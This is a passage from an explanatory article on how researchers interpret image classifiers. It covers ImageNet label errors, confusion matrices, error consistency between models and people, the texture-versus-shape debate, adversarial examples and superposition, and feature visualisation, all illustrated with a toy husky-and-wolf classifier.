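| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | a wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Naming a similar class for an object outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | a chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation, often with the surroundings | 13.8% | a desk with a screen and mouse, but no computer, labelled "desktop computer" |
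| Missing an untypical example of a class | 7.9% | a stove labelled "hamper" |

The panel rated 40.7% of the mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong, such as labelling dough as a jigsaw puzzle. These ratings are partly subjective, and the reviewers admit they are not experts on dogs. But a second network, Greedy Soups, made 249 mistakes with a similar mix of kinds and severity.

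Those were the best networks of 2022. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. Their trained annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. With that last group excluded, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% on the old labels to 77.6% on the new ones. The accuracy of EVA-02, a more accurate network trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%.

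EVA-02's score stays steady even though the new labels turn many of its errors into correct answers and many of its correct answers into errors. The published figures imply that EVA-02 had given the original, wrong label for at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled images that contained a valid class. With 1,000 classes to choose from, it can hardly have done this by chance. It may have learned the labellers' mistakes from the training images, or the pictures may resemble the class on the label. One of them shows a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, and non-experts can barely tell the two snakes apart. Nobody had counted these errors, and the 2022 review could not have found them because it looked only at images where the network disagreed with the label.

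Images that every network gets wrong are especially likely to be mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 validation images that all 66 networks in one group got wrong. Excluding those the annotators were unsure about, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a network could be marked wrong for naming one of the others. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single class in which no network named anything present. About one in five mislabelled images was scored as an error for all 66 networks, compared with about one in sixty correctly labelled images.

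Some shared failures remain after this check. Guo also selected 444 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong and that, according to two separate relabellings, show only the labelled class. Another 36 models, not used in the selection, got just 44% of these images right.

### Classes that networks confuse

A confusion matrix has a row for each correct class and a column for each answer, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. Suppose the toy classifier sees 100 dogs, 20 of them in deep snow, and 100 wolves, 30 of them on bare grass. The "dog" row would show 80 answers of "dog" and 20 of "wolf", and the "wolf" row would show 30 answers of "dog" and 70 of "wolf".

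Researchers often use such a matrix to infer which categories lie close together in the network's activation space. This is reasonable, but the counts depend on the test photographs as well as the network. If a network often mistakes dogs for wolves but never for tables, dogs and wolves presumably lie close together and tables lie further off, since an image near the boundary between two classes needs only a small change to cross it. However, with 60 snowy dogs instead of 20, the toy classifier would make three times as many dog-to-wolf errors with the same weights.

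The clearest pattern in these matrices is hierarchical. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) reordered the rows and columns of confusion matrices from publicly available ImageNet networks to put similar classes side by side. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles. With two groups of equal size, only about half of randomly spread errors would stay within a group. Each block contained smaller blocks. The same structure appeared when the researchers ordered the classes by WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, although the networks had not used this hierarchy in training.

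As a network improves, its errors become a poorer guide to how it arranges its categories, because most of the confusion matrix is empty. Vasudevan and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which classes their network confused. Its 378 mistakes gave 481 confusions, because an image can have several correct labels, but 1,000 classes form almost half a million pairs. Most of the confused pairs came up only once or twice. The two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, came up five times each. Both pairs fit the hierarchy, but the matrix gives almost no information about the rest.

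In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) trained eight networks on 100 ImageNet classes and drew two graphs for each network. One graph linked classes with similar weights in the last layer, and the other linked classes that the network confused. They measured what fraction of the links in one graph also appeared in the other. This overlap tended to be larger for networks in which classes with similar weights were also closely related in WordNet.

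They measured the similarity of weights by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the toy classifier, the cosine between the dog weights, (2, 2, 0), and the wolf weights, (2, 1.8, 1), is 0.94, which fits the confusions. But the equivalent weights for the same classifier, (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0. The equivalent version with the smallest weights overall has a cosine of 0.54. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours that version, so the cosines in real networks aren't arbitrary, but they still depend partly on how training settles the weights. The last layer also computes the scores that lead to the errors, so we should expect some overlap between its weights and the errors whatever the earlier layers do.

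Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, trained a network without labels on small photographs from 50 categories. The training pulled together the activations for altered copies of the same photograph and pushed apart the activations for different photographs. For each pair of categories from a new set of 50, they averaged the activations of ten images per category and assigned further images to the nearer average, without using the last layer. An error means that an image's activations were closer to the wrong category's average, so the resulting matrix measures closeness directly.

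When they grouped the new categories by how often this procedure confused them, the groups largely matched ones that people had defined, such as reptiles. They also compared the network's confusions on ten other categories with those of 2,750 people. The rank correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9 throughout the network, and a network trained with labels reached similar values in its deeper layers. So a network trained without labels can arrange categories in a way fairly similar to how people do. But a confusion matrix pools all the images of a class, so a person and a network could both mistake 5% of cat images for dogs without ever making the mistake on the same image.

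### Failing on the same images

Error consistency compares two observers image by image. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated errors:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

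Suppose one observer is right on 80% of images and the other on 90%. If their errors were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 82% of the images, κ is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. Over 100 images, the observers make 20 and 10 errors, and they share 6 of them, compared with 2 expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters more at high accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and would agree on 90.5% of images by chance alone.

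Accuracy still affects κ after this correction, because a difference in accuracy between two observers limits how high κ can go. In the example, κ would be only 0.62 even if all 10 errors of the better observer were among the other's 20. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, κ is 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time.

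Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare networks with people. According to Vasudevan and colleagues' summary, convolutional networks in a 16-class task made remarkably consistent mistakes with one another, but their mistakes matched people's only slightly more than chance would predict. The two networks in the 2022 review also shared many errors. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of the other network's 378 mistakes but gave the same wrong answer on about 140 of the rest. Greedy Soups was wrong on fewer than 2% of all the images, so if the two networks' errors were unrelated, it would have been wrong on only about seven of those 378.

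Klein and colleagues checked how reliable such comparisons are by reanalysing a 2021 experiment in which 52 networks and usually four to six people per distortion classified photographs that were blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the recorded responses with replacement and recalculated κ each time. People still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, which was the experiment's main result. But each network's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could be noise. Even with 400 images, an interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in that experiment. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%.

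The gap between people and networks may also be smaller than it looks. People in the experiment were closer to one another in accuracy than the networks were to people, and that alone would tend to give pairs of people a higher κ.

More recent results have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models and 19 people on photographs with six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture out of tiles that are themselves small pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by different strategies. That may be so, but a low κ is weak evidence for it when a model is very accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person 70% of the time, κ between them can't exceed 0.22, even if the model fails only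 on images that the person also gets wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that κ with people necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy on distorted images approaches 100%.

"Human-like" also covers a wide range, because some pairs of people agree much more than others. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between pairs of ten people averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. SigLIP, an image-text model, was more accurate than these people, and the correlation between its correct answers and the share of people who got each item right was 0.53. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81. A model's κ with people can exceed the average κ between people, because a model that falls between two people who disagree can be closer to both than they are to each other.

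Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distorted photographs by how hard people found them, to compare models at similar levels of difficulty. Image-text models were the most consistently close to people. The errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers under mild distortion, but less human-like under severe distortion. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The data came from the experiment that Klein and colleagues had re-analysed, which had four people per condition, so the exact order of the models is still doubtful. The comparison between model families is probably more reliable because it averages over several models in each.

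### Why errors coincide

Two networks can fail on the same images more often than chance predicts without representing the categories in the same way. A wrong label can produce this agreement however the networks work inside, as Guo's 1,892 images show. So can a misleading image. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to fail on the same mildly distorted photographs and often chose the same wrong answer, and that models made some of the same errors. They suggest that such errors depend more on the picture than on the viewer.

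Error consistency does not correct for this, because its expected agreement is calculated as if all images were equally hard. Suppose two observers always get the same easy half of the images right, and each independently gets 60% of the hard half right. Each is 80% accurate overall, so their expected agreement is 0.68. They agree on all the easy images and on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall, which gives a κ of 0.25. That is well within the range that Li and colleagues measured between models and people, even though the two observers share only which images they find hard.

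Networks trained on the same photographs can also learn the same errors from them. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 ImageNet validation images have exact copies in the training set, each with a label that differs from the validation label. A standard network, ResNet-50, matched the validation label on only 26.9% of these images, compared with 76.0% overall. When the researchers removed the copies and retrained the network, the match rate on these images rose to 40.2%. The copies can push any network trained on the full set toward the same answers. About two thirds of the copies' training labels that the researchers could check were also acceptable, so many of these answers weren't mistakes.

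Some of the agreement between networks probably comes from their use of similar features, but we can't tell how much from the size of κ. A better test would use correctly labelled images of known difficulty and networks trained on different data.

### From pairs of classes to features

Even a genuine confusion shows only that two classes are close for the network, not which features make them close. One network studied by Filus and colleagues had similar weights for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish. WordNet relates the two only through the very general term "object". To find out why the network linked them, the researchers looked for the training images of each class that least resembled the other class. They found a reef photographed from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the similarity came from the shared underwater setting. The same network also linked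 coral reefs with boletes, a kind of mushroom, probably because both grow in clumps, but the graph doesn't distinguish links due to shape from links due to setting.

Vasudevan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a hammer that their network had labelled "shovel". The ten training images with the most similar activations all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation images was upright or outdoors. The network might have responded to the upright handle, the background, or both. More errors of the same kind wouldn't show which if the upright handle and the outdoor background always appeared together.

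In *NeuroInspect*, Ju, Park and Lee (2023) look inside the network for the feature behind its mistakes. They collect all the mistakes in one class and calculate, for each image, a small change to the activations just before the last layer that would correct the label. They suspect the units that need changing in many of the images, and generate pictures to see what those units respond to. The mistakes narrow down which units to study, but researchers have to study those units to identify the feature. Such a search might reveal a case like the one Ju and colleagues describe, in which a network relies on jets of water to recognise fireboats because the two often appear together in its training photographs. Researchers could test for this by showing the network a photograph of a fireboat with its pumps off.

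## Images altered to find out which cues a network uses

A picture of a fireboat with its pumps off is a good test of whether a network relies on the spraying water, because only the water is missing. Natural errors rarely isolate one cue like this. When a network labelled a hammer "shovel", nobody could tell whether the upright handle or the outdoor setting mattered. Two photographs of the same hammer, one upright in a workshop and one flat on a lawn, might settle the question.

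Testing the toy classifier takes four pictures, showing a husky and a wolf each in snow and on grass. Suppose both animals produce the same fur and muzzle activations as the original husky, 2 and 1.5. The classifier then labels both animals "wolf" in snow and "dog" on grass, so its label depends entirely on the ground. A thousand natural photographs might not show this if nearly all the wolves in them stood in snow and nearly all the dogs on grass.

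Changing only one cue is harder in real photographs. Replacing the snow behind an animal, for example, changes the light and the contrast around its outline too. An edited picture can also look so unlike the training images that a network fails for that reason alone. Both problems recur in the dispute over whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

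Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the usual account of convolutional networks (CNNs), in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole shapes. They first reduced photographs to black silhouettes or edge drawings, which networks recognised much less often than people did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they may have done worse only because such images were unfamiliar.

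The researchers therefore made pictures that looked more natural but contained two contradictory cues. They used style transfer, in which a program repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. This gave them 1,280 images covering 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified every source picture, so they could recognise each shape and each texture. Ten people were given instructions that favoured neither cue, then saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories.

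Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by local texture, whereas people use global shape. To find out whether the architecture was responsible, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. The share of its answers that followed shape rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and ordinary networks may use texture only because it is enough to classify ImageNet images. Consistent with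 this, a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet class among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

The shape score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any of the 1,000 classes. On average, the networks named the shape's class for 4% of the conflict images and the texture's class for 21%, so most answers matched neither. The score also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time.

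### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a network's "texture" answer might have been based on those. It also spread the texture over the whole background, while the shape occupied only part of the picture. The icons that people clicked on were outlines of objects, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

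In a control from the original experiment, Geirhos and colleagues put the texture only inside the object's silhouette and left the background white. The networks then preferred texture less strongly, which is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' objection. But the icons probably don't explain much of the human result, because another ten people who were told to ignore shape and choose the texture still chose the shape a substantial part of the time.

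Burgert and colleagues also object to the idea of a conflict test, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two contradictory cues without needing that cue in a normal photograph. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter, global shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Twenty people took part, choosing from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

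| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76 | 80 | 22 | 86 |
| CLIP, an image-text model | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

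The comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks because the alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter removed about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture gone might keep much less with all of it gone. Most of the photographs were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These photographs probably contain several good cues, so removing one would reduce accuracy less than usual.

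Comparing observers within a column is safer because they all saw the same alteration. Without texture, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. So this network depends on texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A classifier can favor one cue whenever cues conflict and still be accurate without it. Suppose a classifier scores each category by adding 3 if the image has the category's texture and 2 if it has the category's shape. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2, so the classifier follows texture in every such conflict, a texture preference of 100%. But if we smooth the texture out of a normal cat photograph, "cat" still scores 2 and every other category scores 0, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

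Suppose a network uses only shape and texture, and either one is enough for it to choose the right category. Removing one cue at a time would not reduce its accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that it relies on neither. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a network relies on the removed cue, but the absence of a drop may only mean that another cue was enough. Removing cues in pairs helps with this problem, and when Burgert and colleagues did so, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

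### Is local shape different from texture?

The two teams define texture and shape differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A picture of many bottles contains plenty of both, so some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture in 2018 is what Burgert and colleagues called local shape in 2025.

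The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. In both experiments, a standard ResNet-50 depended heavily on small-scale structure and much less on how the whole object is laid out. The papers differ on what that structure is. The 6 by 6 shuffle leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, large enough to show fur but often too small to show a whole ear. If fur were enough for ResNet-50, its accuracy should have fallen less than it did.

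However, the shuffle also adds straight edges that no training photograph contained, and these may have caused the network to fail. Newer training methods sometimes blank out parts of the image, which exposes networks to similar edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results, and we can't tell how much of the rise from 28% to 62% reflects a change in the cues ResNet-50 uses. Image-text models might also perform well on smoothed images because they trained on similar ones. Li and colleagues found many blurred and otherwise degraded pictures in the web data used to train such models.

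One way to avoid the problem of definition is to rearrange the pieces of an image without changing what is inside them. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, so only the arrangement can tell them apart, whatever we call the marks inside each piece. A model scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

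The results varied widely among the 86 trained models. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs. The image-text model SigLIP, with the same architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, did so in 77.8%. Training on repainted photographs, which had raised the shape score from 22% to 81% in 2018, made little or no difference on this test. A shape score also goes up when a network gets worse at using texture, so the retrained network may have learned little about how parts fit together, despite its higher score.

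Kim and colleagues tried to fix the original test by showing the cues separately. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. ResNet-50's texture preference on this test was 0.49, close to even, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But they chose the classes and pictures to balance the two cues, so a score near 0.5 partly reflects that selection. We can't tell from it which cue the network uses for a dog, which has both a distinctive shape and distinctive fur.

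### Changes too small to see

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which cue to alter. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network gives it the wrong label. Researchers set only the size of the change, and a computer search uses the network itself to find the alteration, so the result can expose a cue that no one would have thought to test.

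Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations work by changing real cues. They define a feature as any quantity computed from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label across the data, and robust if it still does so after the worst possible small change to each image. Fur might be both useful and robust. A faint pattern of pixels common in photographs of cats could be just as useful, but a tiny change would erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues think networks learn such "non-robust" features because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

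Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly so that a trained network gave it a different label, then relabeled the image to match. In one version, they labeled every dog "cat", every cat "bird", and so on. To a person, all the labels in the new training set looked wrong. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal photographs with their normal labels.

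A classifier that had learned from the visible contents would label every dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. According to the researchers' summary of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the new classifier got 44% of the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. None of its training images labeled "cat" visibly showed a cat, so it must have learned about cats from the imperceptible changes.

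The experiment shows that the changes carry information about the category that also holds for real photographs, but not what form that information takes. A change could contain a separate, fragile cat pattern or faint traces of many ordinary cat features, each too weak to see. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and mention a researcher who constructed some that do not use non-robust features.

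### Interference as a rival explanation

The rival account blames superposition, the storing of more features than there are units as overlapping directions. If feature *i* has activation *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with every direction of length 1, then reading feature *j* gives

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over all the other features *i*

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because a normal photograph activates few features at once. But suppose 100 features unrelated to cats each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, and someone raises the activation of each by 0.1. Together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the cat reading, as much as the cat feature itself would with an activation of 1.

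Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the photographs, because some patterns that predict "cat" are easy to disturb. On the superposition account, it comes instead from how the network stores its features, so the same pattern could be fragile in one network and robust in another.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the connection between superposition and vulnerability in very small networks, which became easier to fool as they packed in more features per dimension. The paper expressed hesitation about extending this result to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reproduce them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct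 labels to the training set, reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, reproduced the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect. It shows only that robustness training changes the activations, not that superposition caused the errors. They suggest that the mislabelled-images result occurs because the alterations combine parts of useful computations that interfere with one another, but they did not repeat the experiment to test this.

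Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a more specific prediction. If interference causes the errors, the overlaps between class directions should predict how an alteration affects the other classes. An alteration that turns a truck into a car might also raise the network's score for "ship" and lower its score for "horse". In a small artificial task, the alterations closely matched the predicted ones. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its classes apart, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. But the task contained no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe, so the result shows that superposition can cause such errors, not that it usually does.

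They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the class scores. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 with two units in that layer and 0.16 with ten, one per class. The high correlation is probably partly unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers can hardly move independently. The low correlation suggests that overlap between class directions explains little about the alterations when the layer is wide enough. Overlap between features in earlier layers might still matter, since the experiment measured interference only at the last layer, as Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

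*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that whether adversarial training reduces superposition depends on the task and the network. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, making a network robust should generally reduce it. The study used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features each network represented. In two-class tasks, adversarial training made the networks more robust but increased the number of features, in some cases doubling it. In ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet-18 may therefore hold for ImageNet, which is a hard task for a fairly small network, but not in general.

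Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 faint features in every setting he tried. On this account, a network can become robust by dropping fragile features, and superposition falls because there are fewer features left to represent. However, the set-up nearly guarantees this result. The published settings imply that the permitted alteration was at least about five times the size of a faint feature, so the network could hardly have protected those features. The network was also trained to reproduce its input, not to classify it.

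The experiment with mislabelled images is still the best evidence from ordinary photographs, and it supports the view that adversarial changes carry real information about categories. The evidence that superposition causes the errors comes mainly from networks that researchers designed or constrained to have a lot of it. Both explanations could be true of the same network if it stores many fragile features in overlapping directions.

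### The same errors from different activations

If changing only one cue changes the label, the network relies on that cue. If the toy classifier's label for a husky changes to "dog" when grass replaces the snow, we know that the snow affected the label, but not how the classifier stores that cue.

We can see why by replacing the toy classifier's muzzle and snow units with two mixed units. The first unit's activation is the muzzle activation plus the snow activation, and the second's is the muzzle activation plus twice the snow activation. The husky has a muzzle activation of 1.5 and a snow activation of 1, so the mixed units have activations of 2.5 and 3.5. The fur unit, its weights and the zero weights for "table" stay the same.

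| Class | Weight on first mixed unit | Weight on second mixed unit | Husky's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | −2 | 4 + 4×2.5 − 2×3.5 = 7 |
| wolf | 2.6 | −0.8 | 4 + 2.6×2.5 − 0.8×3.5 = 7.7 |

The new version produces the same logits as the original for every possible image. Both label the husky "wolf" in snow and "dog" on grass, and the same imperceptible changes would fool both. In the original, one unit responds to snow. In the new version, no single unit does; instead, the difference between two units' activations represents snow, and both units also respond to muzzles. Nobody could distinguish the two versions by altering the photograph and comparing the outputs, but someone could by recording the activations for two pictures of the same husky, one in snow and one on grass.

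## Images generated to show what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation uses a computer search to generate an image that strongly activates a unit. A person then looks at the image to work out what the unit responds to. This could reveal the toy classifier's snow unit to someone who didn't already suspect snow, whereas recording activations for a husky in snow and on grass would not. It could also distinguish the two versions of the classifier. The image for the original's snow unit should be full of snow and contain no animals, while the image for either mixed unit in the second version should show muzzles and snow together.

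### Climbing from noise

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. It tries to find the image *x* that maximises

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates the gradient, a list of how fast this score would change with each number in the image, and moves the image a small distance along it:

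*x* ← *x* + η × gradient

where η is the step size. Training a network works in much the same way, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. The technique dates from 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made it popular with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1. They took 2,560 steps per picture. The search stops near a local peak, an image that no small change would improve, so starting from different noise can produce a different picture.

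The target can also be a group of units or a direction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of the units that contributed to one prediction, and *SALVE* (2025) visualises directions that a sparse autoencoder learned.

Without the penalty, the search tends to produce an image like television static, full of fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but strongly activate the unit. Adversarial examples come from the same kind of search, started from a photograph instead of noise. Olah and colleagues suspect that the static arises partly because convolutional networks skip or pool neighbouring positions, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient.

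Suppose that an image's score is its activation minus λ times its penalty. Static gives a unit an activation of 12 and has a penalty of 40, while a patch of fur gives an activation of 9 and has a penalty of 10. If λ is 0.05, the static scores 10 and the fur 8.5, so the static wins. If λ is 0.2, the fur wins by 7 to 4. If λ is 1, both scores are negative, and a blank grey image with no activation and no penalty beats both. The picture therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ as well as on the unit.

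### Steering the search towards natural images

A common penalty, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses static but also discourages real edges, so researchers have looked for other ways to keep the picture natural.

One way to make the generated images look more natural is to adjust wave patterns instead of individual pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. In a Fourier parametrisation, the search adjusts these waves, scaled so that broad patterns are easier to change than fine ones. The same images still score highest, but the search is more likely to reach a local maximum that looks natural.

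Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this stops working in deeper networks. When they used it to picture the classes of a vision transformer, the results contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average in ImageNet photographs and lets the search adjust only the phases, because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no λ. The only information it takes from real photographs is this one set of averages, which is the same for every unit.

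Random transformations also reduce static: the program shifts, resizes or rotates the image slightly before each step. Static that excites the unit only in one exact alignment then adds little to the unit's average activation, while a dog's ear still excites an ear unit after moving a few pixels.

Generating several images at once, with an extra term that favours differences between them, helps avoid reading too much into one image. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit whose single visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some images in a varied set had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit's images showed cats, foxes and cars. However, favouring differences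 can itself introduce irrelevant details such as eyes.

The most realistic pictures come from generative priors. Researchers train a second network to generate photographs, then search only among the images it can produce. But if this generator has learned to produce whole dogs, it may produce one for a unit that responds only to ears. The viewer can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

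### Pictures of a class

If the target is a class's logit, the picture shows what raises that class's score, including things that are not part of the object. The toy classifier's "wolf" weights on fur, muzzle and snow are all positive, so the search would fill the image with all three. The snow would reveal the shortcut even if no one had found a misclassified husky. The picture would also show that the classifier associates wolves with fur, which the explanation of the husky's label left out.

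However, a logit picture can change even if the classifier's behaviour stays the same. For the equivalent version with "wolf" weights of 0, 0 and 1, the "wolf" picture would contain only snow. The equivalent version with the smallest weights overall, which training tends to favour, has "wolf" weights of about 0.67, 0.53 and 0.67, so its picture would show all three features again.

Maximising the probability of "wolf" avoids this problem, because the probability is the same in every version. But the picture would show fur and snow without a muzzle, because once there is enough fur to rule out "table", a muzzle helps "dog" slightly more than "wolf". Olah and colleagues noticed the same tendency in real networks, where the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely. They got better-looking pictures by maximising the logits instead.

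Context also appears in pictures from real classifiers. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, visualised the three channels in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 that mattered most to the class "pineapple". The pictures showed collections of fruit, which also appear in many of the training photographs of pineapples. For several animals, they also visualised the five most important directions found by another program. Grass was among the five for both "rabbit" and "German shepherd", and water was among the five for "bear".

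### Matching photographs instead of maximising activation

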